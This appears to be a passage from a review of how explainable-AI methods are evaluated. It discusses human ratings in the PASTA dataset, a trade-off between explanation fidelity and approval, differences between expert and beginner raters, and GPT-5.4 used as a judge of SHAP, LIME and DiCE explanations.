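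A much larger set of ratings suggests that people prefer pictures. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people in a dataset called PASTA, which they describe in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. The paper's 2024 preprint describes 14 methods that produce heatmaps and six that use concepts. A concept-based model first estimates whether an image contains things such as a wheel or a tail, then predicts the class from these estimates. Its explanation is a number for each concept, which makes it the closest thing in PASTA to a list of linear contributions.

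The annotators generally preferred heatmaps to concept-based explanations, rating them higher for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and agreement with their own reasoning. However, the two kinds of explanation described different classifiers, because a concept-based explanation requires a classifier built for the purpose. The annotators may have preferred heatmaps partly because the concept-based classifier was worse.

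Annotators tended to prefer techniques "like LIME and SHAP", according to the paper's introduction, but they gave the best ratings to FullGrad, a heatmap method based on gradients. They also favoured methods that simplify a network's internal activations before drawing the map. The finding gives no reason to choose between SHAP and LIME, and because it concerns heatmaps of photos, it is weak evidence about bar charts for loan applicants.

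### Can raters tell whether an explanation is correct?

One question in PASTA asked annotators whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class. This rewards explanations that look sensible, even if the classifier relied on the wrong features. If a classifier recognises huskies by the background, a false heatmap that highlights the dog would get a better rating than a correct one.

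Kazmierczak and colleagues produced an example of this conflict. They trained a network to predict the annotators' answers to that question, then used it to adjust RISE, which builds heatmaps by hiding random parts of an image. The setting λ controlled how much the predicted rating counted, from 0 (ordinary RISE) to 1 (only the rating). The table shows the results for the two images in the paper, with fidelity measured by faithfulness correlation.

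| λ | Room: fidelity | Room: predicted rating | Monument: fidelity | Monument: predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 4.13 | 0.069 | 2.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 4.19 | 0.073 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 4.32 | 0.067 | 3.15 |

For the photo of a room, fidelity fell by two thirds while the predicted rating rose by 0.19 points. The heatmap began to highlight some areas that had not mattered and leave out others that had. For the monument, fidelity hardly changed. Two images are too few to show how often the conflict occurs, and the network is only a moderate substitute for people. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the annotators' usual answers, compared with 0.84 for a typical annotator. But the first image shows that optimising explanations for approval can make them less accurate.

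The altered faces have a similar weakness. Luss and colleagues' method could include an oval face as an attribute in its explanations, but the classifier that detected oval faces was right on only 64% of test images. In some explanations, the reason someone was not smiling was the lack of an oval face. A participant could find such an explanation clear and useful but have no way to know whether the altered face was really more oval.

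Expertise may help people notice such problems. Chouman and colleagues had 15 people rate explanations from 1 to 5, and about half of the explanations concerned a VAE trained on faces. These were a language model's answers to questions such as what a certain latent factor represents, based on stored statistics about the factor. They were not latent traversals and did not explain a prediction.

| Quality rated | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
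|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.75 |
| Correct | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Useful | 3.89 | 4.07 | 3.50 |
| Trustworthy | 4.16 | 3.98 | 3.55 |
| Average of all seven qualities | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |

Beginners gave higher ratings than experts for all seven qualities, and the gap was largest for correctness, which beginners are least able to check. The pattern was similar for questions about an image classifier. But there were only 15 raters across three levels of expertise, so a few strict experts could account for the difference. The raters did not score any other kind of explanation, so there is no baseline for the VAE answers' average of 4.01. That average is evidence that people liked a language model's descriptions of latent factors, but it doesn't show that they would like the factors themselves or could use them to judge a prediction.

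### Language models as judges

Ratings from people are expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. They instructed it to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge. The explanations came from five methods, none of which used a VAE. The methods included SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

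No method had the highest ratings on every criterion. SHAP came first for faithfulness, for transparency and for giving enough information to judge the prediction. DiCE came first for clarity and for helping users decide what to do next. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's performance, came first for simplicity and for helping users trust the model to the right degree. The ratings were generally lowest when GPT-5.4 answered as an end user.

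To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate SHAP and DiCE explanations for one customer of a telephone company. Average ratings from people and GPT-5.4 for four explanations on each of the eight qualities had a rank correlation of 0.693 across the 32 pairs. Much of this correlation could come from differences between the qualities. In the main study, GPT-5.4's average rating was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for helping users act. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for helping users act, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if GPT-5.4's ratings don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

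GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations in the same order as people did for simplicity and transparency. For helping users act, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.894, so the explanations that people found more helpful tended to get lower ratings from GPT-5.4. With only four explanations per quality, any of these figures could be due to chance, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe them as exploratory. The comparison with people did not include LIME, so the study offers no human evidence for GPT-5.4's ranking of SHAP above LIME.

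The faithfulness ratings deserve particular caution because GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, a description of the task and the name of the method, but could not test the model. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in these ratings, as would be expected if GPT-5.4 largely judged each method by reputation. When the researchers removed the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, the change in the model's output had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.127). The ratings correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input (0.749), but the researchers note that this may just reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.
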